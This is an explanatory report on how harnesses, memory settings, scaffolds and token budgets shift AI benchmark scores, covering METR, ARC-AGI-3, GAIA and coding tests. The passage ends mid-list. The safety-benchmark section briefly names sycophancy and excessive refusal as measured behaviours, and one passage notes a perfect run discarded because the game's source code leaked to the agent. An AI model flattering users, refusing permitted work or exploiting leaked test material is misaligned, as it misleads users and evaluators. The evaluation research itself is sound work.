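The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation describes a test as having three parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that attempts them, and a scorer. The solver can be a single model call, the built-in ReAct agent, or an outside product such as Claude Code or Codex. A tester can therefore change the scaffold while keeping the tasks and scorer, which makes it much easier to find what caused a change in the score. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

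According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the safety lab Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing "features which would take us ...". Other governments also use Inspect, and METR has built its testing platform on top of it. Sharing a framework makes results easier to reproduce, but a fault in Inspect, or a poor default that nobody changes, could lower scores at several organisations at once.

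METR's switch from its Vivaria framework to Inspect shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a harness from other factors. METR built Vivaria in 2023 and used it for its original time-horizon estimates. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced the switch and gave new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

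That is weak reassurance, because the intervals were very wide. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, but the old interval ran from 110 minutes to 1,268. A new estimate of half the old one, or four times it, would also have fallen inside that interval.

METR changed its tasks at the same time. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes in individual estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

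To isolate the effect of the framework, METR ran five models on the original tasks in both systems.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The intervals overlap for every model, but METR also compared each model's scores task by task. This test is more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. It showed that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit them slightly better.

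The difference almost disappeared on the new tasks, where o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The framework probably had a small effect overall, though it mattered for some models on some tasks. Neither comparison included GPT-5, so METR's figures do not show how much of its 55% rise came from the change of harness.

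## How memory settings changed ARC-AGI-3 scores

A harness can affect scores far more than METR's move to Inspect did. In July 2026, OpenAI changed two settings that control what its model remembers during a game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model's score on the same games nearly tripled.

### The games and the scoring

ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten people tried each game and at least two solved it completely, while the best model at launch scored 0.5%.

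The score rewards fast learning. If a typical successful human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model earns (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus available for beating the human count. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns 25%. ARC Prize stops the run at five times as many actions, when the level would be worth only 4%. Later levels also count for more, because each level is weighted by its number. In a six-level game, the last three levels carry 15/21 of the score, or 71%, so a model that starts well and then forgets what it learned loses most of the points.

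ARC Prize made 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games for official scores and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The semi-private games are secret, but they could leak because ARC Prize has to send them to the model makers' servers during a test.

### What the harness discarded

The standard harness was deliberately simple, with no tools and the same short prompt for every model. ARC Prize told the model in that prompt to reply with its next action, and added that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

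GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in this harness, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to how the harness handled memory.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. In one public game, cd82, the player rotates a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Suppose the model works this out and replies "ACTION3", the key that rotates the bucket. On the next turn, its input includes that action and the changed picture, but not the plan behind the move unless the model wrote it in its reply. Without the plan, the model has to work out the game again and may reach a different conclusion.

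Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is called truncation. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model can see at most 42 grids, and fewer if a move triggers an animation with several frames. The model first loses its early moves, in which it tested what each key does. It also loses the notes in its old replies, so it can keep a note only by copying it into new ones. OpenAI adds that the model spends much of the game with a nearly full context window, which can slightly impair its performance.

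These settings cast doubt on an earlier explanation for the models' failures. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had learned what the rotation key did in cd82 by its fourth action and had seen the dipping by its sixth, but never combined the two. GPT-5.5 named the right idea in another game but kept returning to other theories. ARC Prize concluded that the models could not turn observations into an understanding of how the game worked. That may be partly true, but a capable model that cannot see its earlier reasoning could fail the same way.

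### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI replaced the first setting with retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next. It replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long. Both are standard in its products ChatGPT and Codex.

On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says that when Sol's reasoning was retained, it thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction then raised the score further and saved more tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, not how much each setting contributed. Because the human baseline counts only people who finished the level, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

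The memory settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% in the standard harness to 38.3%. The official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% would overstate the effect of the settings. Of the 30.5 points between those two scores, 5.5 come from the change of games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private games and the official harness. ARC Prize reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it tested the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at high reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before answering. OpenAI ran Sol at maximum. The two figures therefore do not show which model is better.

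There is also no reliable way to convert a public score into a semi-private one. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's results. But ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that the public games are harder and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

### GPT-6 Astra at equal effort

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness and in a new one, the Provider Adapter, which uses the maker's own retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

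| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

ARC Prize's summary compares 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter to 99.9% at high effort with it. The adapter added 36 points when both runs used maximum effort and 45 when both used high effort. The 99.9% is also the best of six adapter scores, and because ARC Prize runs each test only once, the small differences among those six may be chance. The gap between the harnesses is far too large to be chance. The adapter also cost less at every effort level.

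By September, the standard harness encouraged models to take notes. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) quotes the instruction from that month's version: "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". The harness kept these visible notes and the recent moves, but still discarded private reasoning and the oldest turns. Astra used its own shorthand to note details such as its position, what it was carrying and the next few moves.

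The notes may explain an odd result in the table. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. When private reasoning is off, a model has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

Press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Those scores are from the same games but different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, although ARC Prize changed its prompt between April and September, which may have affected this comparison too. Constantin's title overstates the harness's role, because Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction and still reached only 38.3% on the public games.

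### Separating the settings

The adapter changes several things at once, so Astra's scores don't show which matters most. Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, tested the changes separately.

In a first experiment, a model had to recall a fact from many steps earlier and choose it from ten options. With the full history, GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, was always right. When the harness dropped old turns, Luna was still always right if it could look the fact up again. If it could not, it was right in only 15 of 200 episodes, no better than guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 was likewise right in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up and in none when it could not.

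This helps explain why truncation does more damage in some tasks than in others. An agent repairing the invoicing program can reopen the discount file, but a player who has forgotten what a key does can at best press it again, which uses up actions and lowers the score. A conclusion drawn from twenty earlier moves is even harder to recover.

Lencevicius also found that, with Luna, dropping old turns cost 2.9 to 4 times as much as keeping the full history, even though it used fewer tokens. Dropping turns keeps changing the start of the prompt, so the provider can reuse less of its earlier computation. This may be one reason Astra's runs cost more in the standard harness.

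The second experiment used Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changed the standard harness into the adapter one step at a time.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarising old turns was enough to close 86% of the gap when the model was also invited to take notes. On cd82, the paint game, the full change of harness raised the score from 6.9% to 73.0%. ARC Prize had diagnosed a different model in May, but this result shows that a model can fail the game largely because of its harness.

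The effect of sending back private reasoning is much less certain. Each score comes from one run per game, and Lencevicius chose the four games partly because the published gap was large. One game had two runs without notes or private reasoning, which scored 71% and 18%. The table counts the second, which allowed longer summaries. If it counted the first, the score in the third row would be 49.7%, and private reasoning would account for about a third of the gap instead of more than half.

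ARC Prize's own runs of the same model on all 25 public games fit the idea that losing history lowers scores. On the first two levels, the model cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached in the standard harness and 47 of 50 in the adapter. From level 4 on, it cleared 15 of 26 in the standard harness and 63 of 75 in the adapter. Because a run ends at the first level it fails, these figures largely reflect where each run stopped, which makes them weaker evidence than they appear.

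### The November results

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness in November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the same harness and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. It gives one score per model without naming the harness, although ARC Prize's policy is to label each result. GPT-6.2's 100% is the adapter score, and Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably is too, since it is far above 79%. If so, the choice of harness decides whether Fable 5.2 or Astra comes first. The same column lists GPT-5.6's standard-harness score of 7.78% and a score of 99.95% for GPT-6. Much of that 92-point jump in under two months is due to the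 change of harness.

Scores this close to 100% leave almost no room to tell the models apart. Fable 5.2 and Astra still differ by about 9 points in the standard harness. AISI's token cap similarly keeps enough failures in its data to measure a trend. But if both models solve nearly everything with their usual memory, their ranking in the standard harness mostly reflects how well they perform without it.

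### Claude Opus 5 and the public games

In August, NVIDIA announced that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". The 30% is ARC Prize's semi-private score at high effort, while the 100% covers only the 25 public games, at a different effort setting. NVIDIA acknowledges both differences later in the announcement and warns against treating the gap as a measure of what AVO contributed.

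NVIDIA originally used AVO to write faster programs for graphics chips, and gave it a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept this general core and added an interface to the games. It took several elements of the interface from *VISTA* (2026), a harness for interactive games that had already solved all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5. NVIDIA wrote its own version and used text grids where VISTA mainly used images.

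This matters because it is easy to fit a harness to the public games. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves, and its official leaderboard does not accept public scores. Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, describes another harness that reached 100% with Opus 5, and concludes that the public score now barely distinguishes between systems. Wu also rejected one perfect run because the game's source code had leaked to the agent. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that even automated harness search raises scores on these games.

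NVIDIA's run is good evidence that Opus 5 can solve these 25 games with the right memory and tools, but much weaker evidence about games that nobody has seen. When ARC Prize verifies an outside system, it requires the public and semi-private scores to be within 15 points of each other, but NVIDIA reports no semi-private score.

### A common harness or the maker's own

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every model the same interface, which makes differences in score easier to attribute to the models. It also believes that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide what to write down. Because the notes are visible, outsiders can see where a model went wrong, whereas ARC Prize cannot read the private reasoning that the adapter carries forward.

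The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues against custom harnesses because they can measure the ingenuity of their designers. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other games. In a variant of one game, a custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The paper takes this as clear evidence that such gains don't carry over to new games. The 97.1% score also shows that the original 0% badly understated what the model could do in the first game.

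OpenAI argues that a test should match real use. It trains and deploys its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests them in a setup nobody uses. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored far higher with the adapter, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

In a reply reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet instead ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can turn on. Chollet said that using different settings for different makers could make comparisons less equal, but that this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two settings meet this standard, a harness that replays human moves does not, and AVO falls somewhere in between.

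Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, is better than choosing one. A harness with summaries and notes may also be a good compromise. In the experiment on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model scored 63% with such a harness, close to its 72% with the adapter. The harness doesn't use any maker's private reasoning format, so ARC Prize could offer it to every model on equal terms, though someone would first need to repeat the result on more games and models.

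The choice of memory settings is easier when testing for dangerous capabilities. Any paying customer can use retained reasoning and compaction, so even a novice attacker would have them. A low score without them is very weak evidence about what that attacker could achieve.

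## What controlled comparisons of scaffolds found

Lencevicius and OpenAI changed only what a harness kept in memory. Other researchers held the model and the tasks fixed and replaced the whole scaffold. Their results range from gaps of 28 percentage points to no measurable difference.

### Large gaps on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant. Answering them takes web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on 139 of the questions (53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next), with three attempts at each. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

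The baseline was the ReAct agent that Inspect's library supplies for GAIA. In the second scaffold, a planner listed the next steps, an actor carried them out, and a rater either accepted the answer or sent the work back. Starace based this design on METR's Triframe but renamed it because the two differ substantially. In the third scaffold, the model wrote a full plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. On the harder level, the models answered these shares of questions correctly:

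| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes attempts that were cut short by a software fault. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own software library did not recognise, which ended 314 attempts, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. The fault occurred after the harness had trimmed web addresses from the history, which happens in longer runs, so the lost attempts may have been on harder questions. If they were, 28 points is too high.

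The ReAct baseline also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so comparisons with it measure the combined effect of the tools and the loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus's scores in them were within 1.3 points of each other. But Haiku scored 26 points higher with a rater than with a fixed plan, while Gemini scored 11 points lower, so the structure of the loop affected those two models even when the tools were the same.

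Starace also turned reasoning off for every model to control costs. A planner and a rater may do some of the deliberation that a reasoning model would do anyway, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

Finally, the gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so chance alone will make it positive. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap may be due only to chance, since no two of its scaffolds differ by a statistically significant amount.

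### Small gaps in coding

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each, with a 15-minute limit per task. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the tokens used per solved task.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48%, 28,000 | 38%, 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50%, 841,000 | 46%, 843,000 |
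| OpenCode | 50%, 1.15 million | 46%, 1.55 million |

The success rates differ by at most 8 points for either model, while token use differs about fortyfold. The fortyfold figure is doubtful because Goose's count works out at only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that even mini-SWE-agent, a very light harness, sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, before any history. Goose's count therefore probably omits text that Goose sends repeatedly, which OpenCode's count includes. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes, but they consider the ratio robust.

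The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose usually gave up when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. A tester can learn more from how the scaffolds failed than from their success rates, because an agent that runs out of time may need only a longer limit.

With 50 tasks and one run, an 8-point gap could easily be chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found swings of up to 27 points for a single model. But repeating one run with nothing changed moved the score by 13 points.

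Liu and Han used such reruns as a baseline. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

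A rough calculation shows how large a gap has to be before it means anything. If two runs disagree on a share d of n tasks, and neither set-up is really better, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

√(d / n).

When two scaffolds get different results on 13% of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. A real difference has to be about twice that size to be distinguished from chance, or roughly 11 points on the smaller set and 3.4 on the larger one. Liu and Han ran four of the models on the larger set, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

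They also found exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. In 34 of OpenCode's runs, a reply hit the length limit and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue, which Claude Code does. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, so a tester who tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

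The difference in cost between harnesses also depended on the model. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR published a comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, and estimated a time horizon for each combination.

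METR judged the differences with a bootstrap, which draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, allowing repeats. It then recalculates both horizons, notes which is longer, and repeats the process many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. That leans towards Triframe, but by the usual standard METR could call Codex worse only if it won fewer than 2.5% of samples.

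METR also checked whether a shortage of tokens had held the products back. It plotted the score at each level of token use, counting every unfinished run as a failure. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off by the limit of 8 million tokens. METR therefore repeated the measurement with a limit of 32 million. The horizon barely changed, so the products probably would not have shown a large advantage with more tokens.

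The result does not prove that the scaffolds are equally good, because time-horizon estimates are so uncertain that METR could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. METR also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in Codex, though METR doubts it would more than double the horizon. METR thinks small changes, such as telling agents not to give up early, might improve both products moderately.

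METR suggests that the products have no clear advantage because its test tasks run unattended, whereas people normally use the products interactively and check the work as it proceeds. METR's earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also showed no major improvement.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar result for 36 AI research tasks. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each developer's own harness. Switching harnesses changed a model's best score from three attempts by at most 0.035 and its average score by up to 0.055. The ranking of the models stayed the same. A weaker harness seems to have made these models less consistent without lowering their best results much, so repeated attempts may make up for part of its weakness.

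### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

How much Claude Code appears to improve a model's score can depend on the scaffold it is compared with. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists the model in Claude Code at 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual corrections to the grading. If the 42% came from Princeton's usual scaffold, CORE-Agent, under the original grading, then the change of scaffold accounts for about 36 points of the rise and the grading corrections for about 18. Claude Code gave the same model no measurable gain over METR's ReAct scaffold, so CORE-Agent was probably a much weaker baseline for Opus 4.5, although the two tests also used different tasks.

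In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe the original project, which covered 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. On several benchmarks, they ran both a specialist scaffold and a general-purpose one. They excluded one customer-service scaffold because of leaked test data, which shows that a scaffold can inflate a score as well as lower it.

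Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that most specialist scaffolds raised accuracy compared with a single general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, it helped some models and hurt others. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Some of the specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

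Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a later version of the data to ask whether different scaffolds rank models in the same order. With a large number of tasks, their measure of agreement approaches

ρ = V_model / (V_model + V_match),

where V_model is the variance between models that persists whatever the scaffold, and V_match is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. A value of 1 means that every scaffold gives the same ranking. The estimates, which also allow for the limited number of tasks, ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench. They are imprecise, because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and the lowest could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

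Adding tasks does little to fix this. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty comes mainly from testing so few scaffolds.

Someone testing for danger also can't rely on a high ρ, because a scaffold that lowers every model's score equally does not change ρ. CORE-Bench has the most consistent rankings of the nine benchmarks, yet changing the scaffold there seems to have raised Opus 4.5's score by about 36 points.

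### Scaffolds and safety benchmarks

Scaffolds can also change how safely a model appears to behave. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 answers that six models gave either directly or through one of three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as equivalent to no effect. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

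Much of that drop may come from the scaffold's handling of multiple-choice questions. When it split one up, it usually left out the answer options, so the model received an open-ended question in most of the separate calls. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended versions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so the shift does not show that the models became more or less safe.

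The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and recommends that an independent team repeat the work with another model. The questions were short tests of what models say, so they reveal little about how an agent behaves over a long task.

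### Whether the gaps shrink as models improve

If better models need less help, scaffolds should matter less over time. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* seems at first to support this for SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% in six scaffolds. The entry for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5" ranges only from 73.2% to 77.6% in public scaffolds, or up to 80.9% if Anthropic's own scaffold is included.

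But that entry mixes two models. The 73.2% is Opus 4's score, and the higher scores are Opus 4.5's. A note in the survey gives Opus 4 a score of 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, so the range from mini-SWE-agent to Anthropic's scaffold is 5.6 points for Opus 4 and 4.1 points for Opus 4.5.

Both are still much narrower than 20 points, partly because a model scoring 77% in its worst scaffold can gain at most 23 points. This limit probably doesn't explain all of the narrowing, because the best scaffold avoids 30% of the worst one's failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about 17% for each Opus model. The evidence is weak, though, because the newer models ran in only two or three scaffolds, and the scores come from different sources with different reasoning settings.

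*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison of seven harnesses on 350 coding tasks. Depending on the harness, the stronger model, GLM 5.1, scored from 62.9% to 73.1%, and the weaker one, Qwen 3.6-flash, scored from 38.5% to 62.8%. In this test, the choice of harness affected the weaker model's score more.

Other results, however, show large differences between harnesses. The survey compared scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for 20 models, each run in at least three harnesses, and found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's highest and lowest scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. These are leaderboard entries, and teams may have tuned their harnesses to the tasks, so an untuned harness would probably add less than these gaps suggest.

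Starace's results for the three Claude models suggest how both patterns could hold. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, it was 26, 22 and 28. These figures exclude the attempts lost to the software fault. A strong model may do an easy task well in almost any scaffold but still need a good one for a task near the limit of its ability. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually involve tasks near that limit, so testers should not put less work into elicitation just because a model is more capable.

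### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the weaker scaffold lacked. In the clearest example, from Zheng and colleagues, GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of tasks with a minimal connection between one harness and the benchmark, and 71.2% with a full connection. With the minimal connection, the scorer could not apply 69% of the submitted changes to the code. The memory settings in ARC-AGI-3 and the missing answer options in the map-reduce scaffold are similar faults. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all give a model what it needs for an ordinary repair, and the differences between them are small.

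The type of task also matters, because a coding agent can often work around a weakness in its scaffold. Liu and Han removed either the editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5 still scored within one task of its normal results, presumably because it could do the same work another way. An agent looking for a fact on the web has no test it can run to find out that its answer is wrong. Task type does not fully explain the gaps between scaffolds, since they are also large on Terminal-Bench, where agents have a command line.

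Training is the least settled explanation. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may benefit from training Claude inside Claude Code. There is little evidence of such an advantage. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 had no clear advantage in Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a harness from outside Anthropic. A tester should include the developer's own harness but has no good reason to assume it will be the best.

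### Which scaffolds to try

These results support a simple procedure for a tester with limited time:

1. Start with a ReAct loop and make sure it has every tool the task needs, keeps the relevant history and passes on the whole question. Read some failed runs to check. The largest gains in these studies came from repairing faults of this kind.
2. Run that baseline twice on a set of practice tasks, to see how much the results change by chance.
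3. Run the same tasks in the developer's own harness, and in one scaffold with a different structure, such as Triframe or a planner with a rater.
4. Keep a scaffold if its lead is more than about twice √(d / n), using the d from the two baseline runs. Also keep it if it repeatedly solves tasks that the baseline never does.
5. If no scaffold passes, use the cheapest and spend the remaining time on tools and budget.

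With 45 practice tasks, this procedure will detect a missing tool but not a 5-point improvement. For a ceiling test, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. The best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, so the tester should run the best scaffold again on new tasks before reporting its score. The tester also has to repeat the comparison for each model, since OpenCode was the worst of three harnesses for one model and the best for another.

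## Setting the budget of tokens and attempts

Once a scaffold works, the simplest way to find more ability is often to let the agent run longer by raising its limit on tokens, turns (calls to the model), time or money.

### Why a cap hides ability

Longer jobs need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent used to solve it. Across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, the relationship was roughly

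tokens ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important ones when testing for dangerous capabilities. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a task set in a simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens, but AISI's series on the growth of cyber ability allows 2.5 million per task.

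Time limits can have the same effect. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. The extra time helped because an agent can only find out how hard a draft task is by running the other model on it, and then needs time to adjust the draft.

A token cap lowers newer models' scores more because they make better use of a long run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed results because models lost track of their work and did not recover from mistakes. If a model is permanently stuck after two million tokens, stopping the test at 2.5 million doesn't change its score. Tillman (2026) adds in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving with computation well beyond the most they used on any one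 task in training. Testers therefore can't use the length of the training tasks to estimate when more computation will stop helping a model.

AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, and the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

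More tokens don't always help, as METR's runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code showed. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design test, GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million tokens per task and scored 0.48, while GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million and scored 0.75.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured the effect of budgets across several fields. AISI ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cyber tests, for a total of 12 models. It made three changes to the usual set-up:

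- **Larger budgets:** 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, and 50 or 100 million on the cyber tests.
- **Compaction:** this started once the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens.
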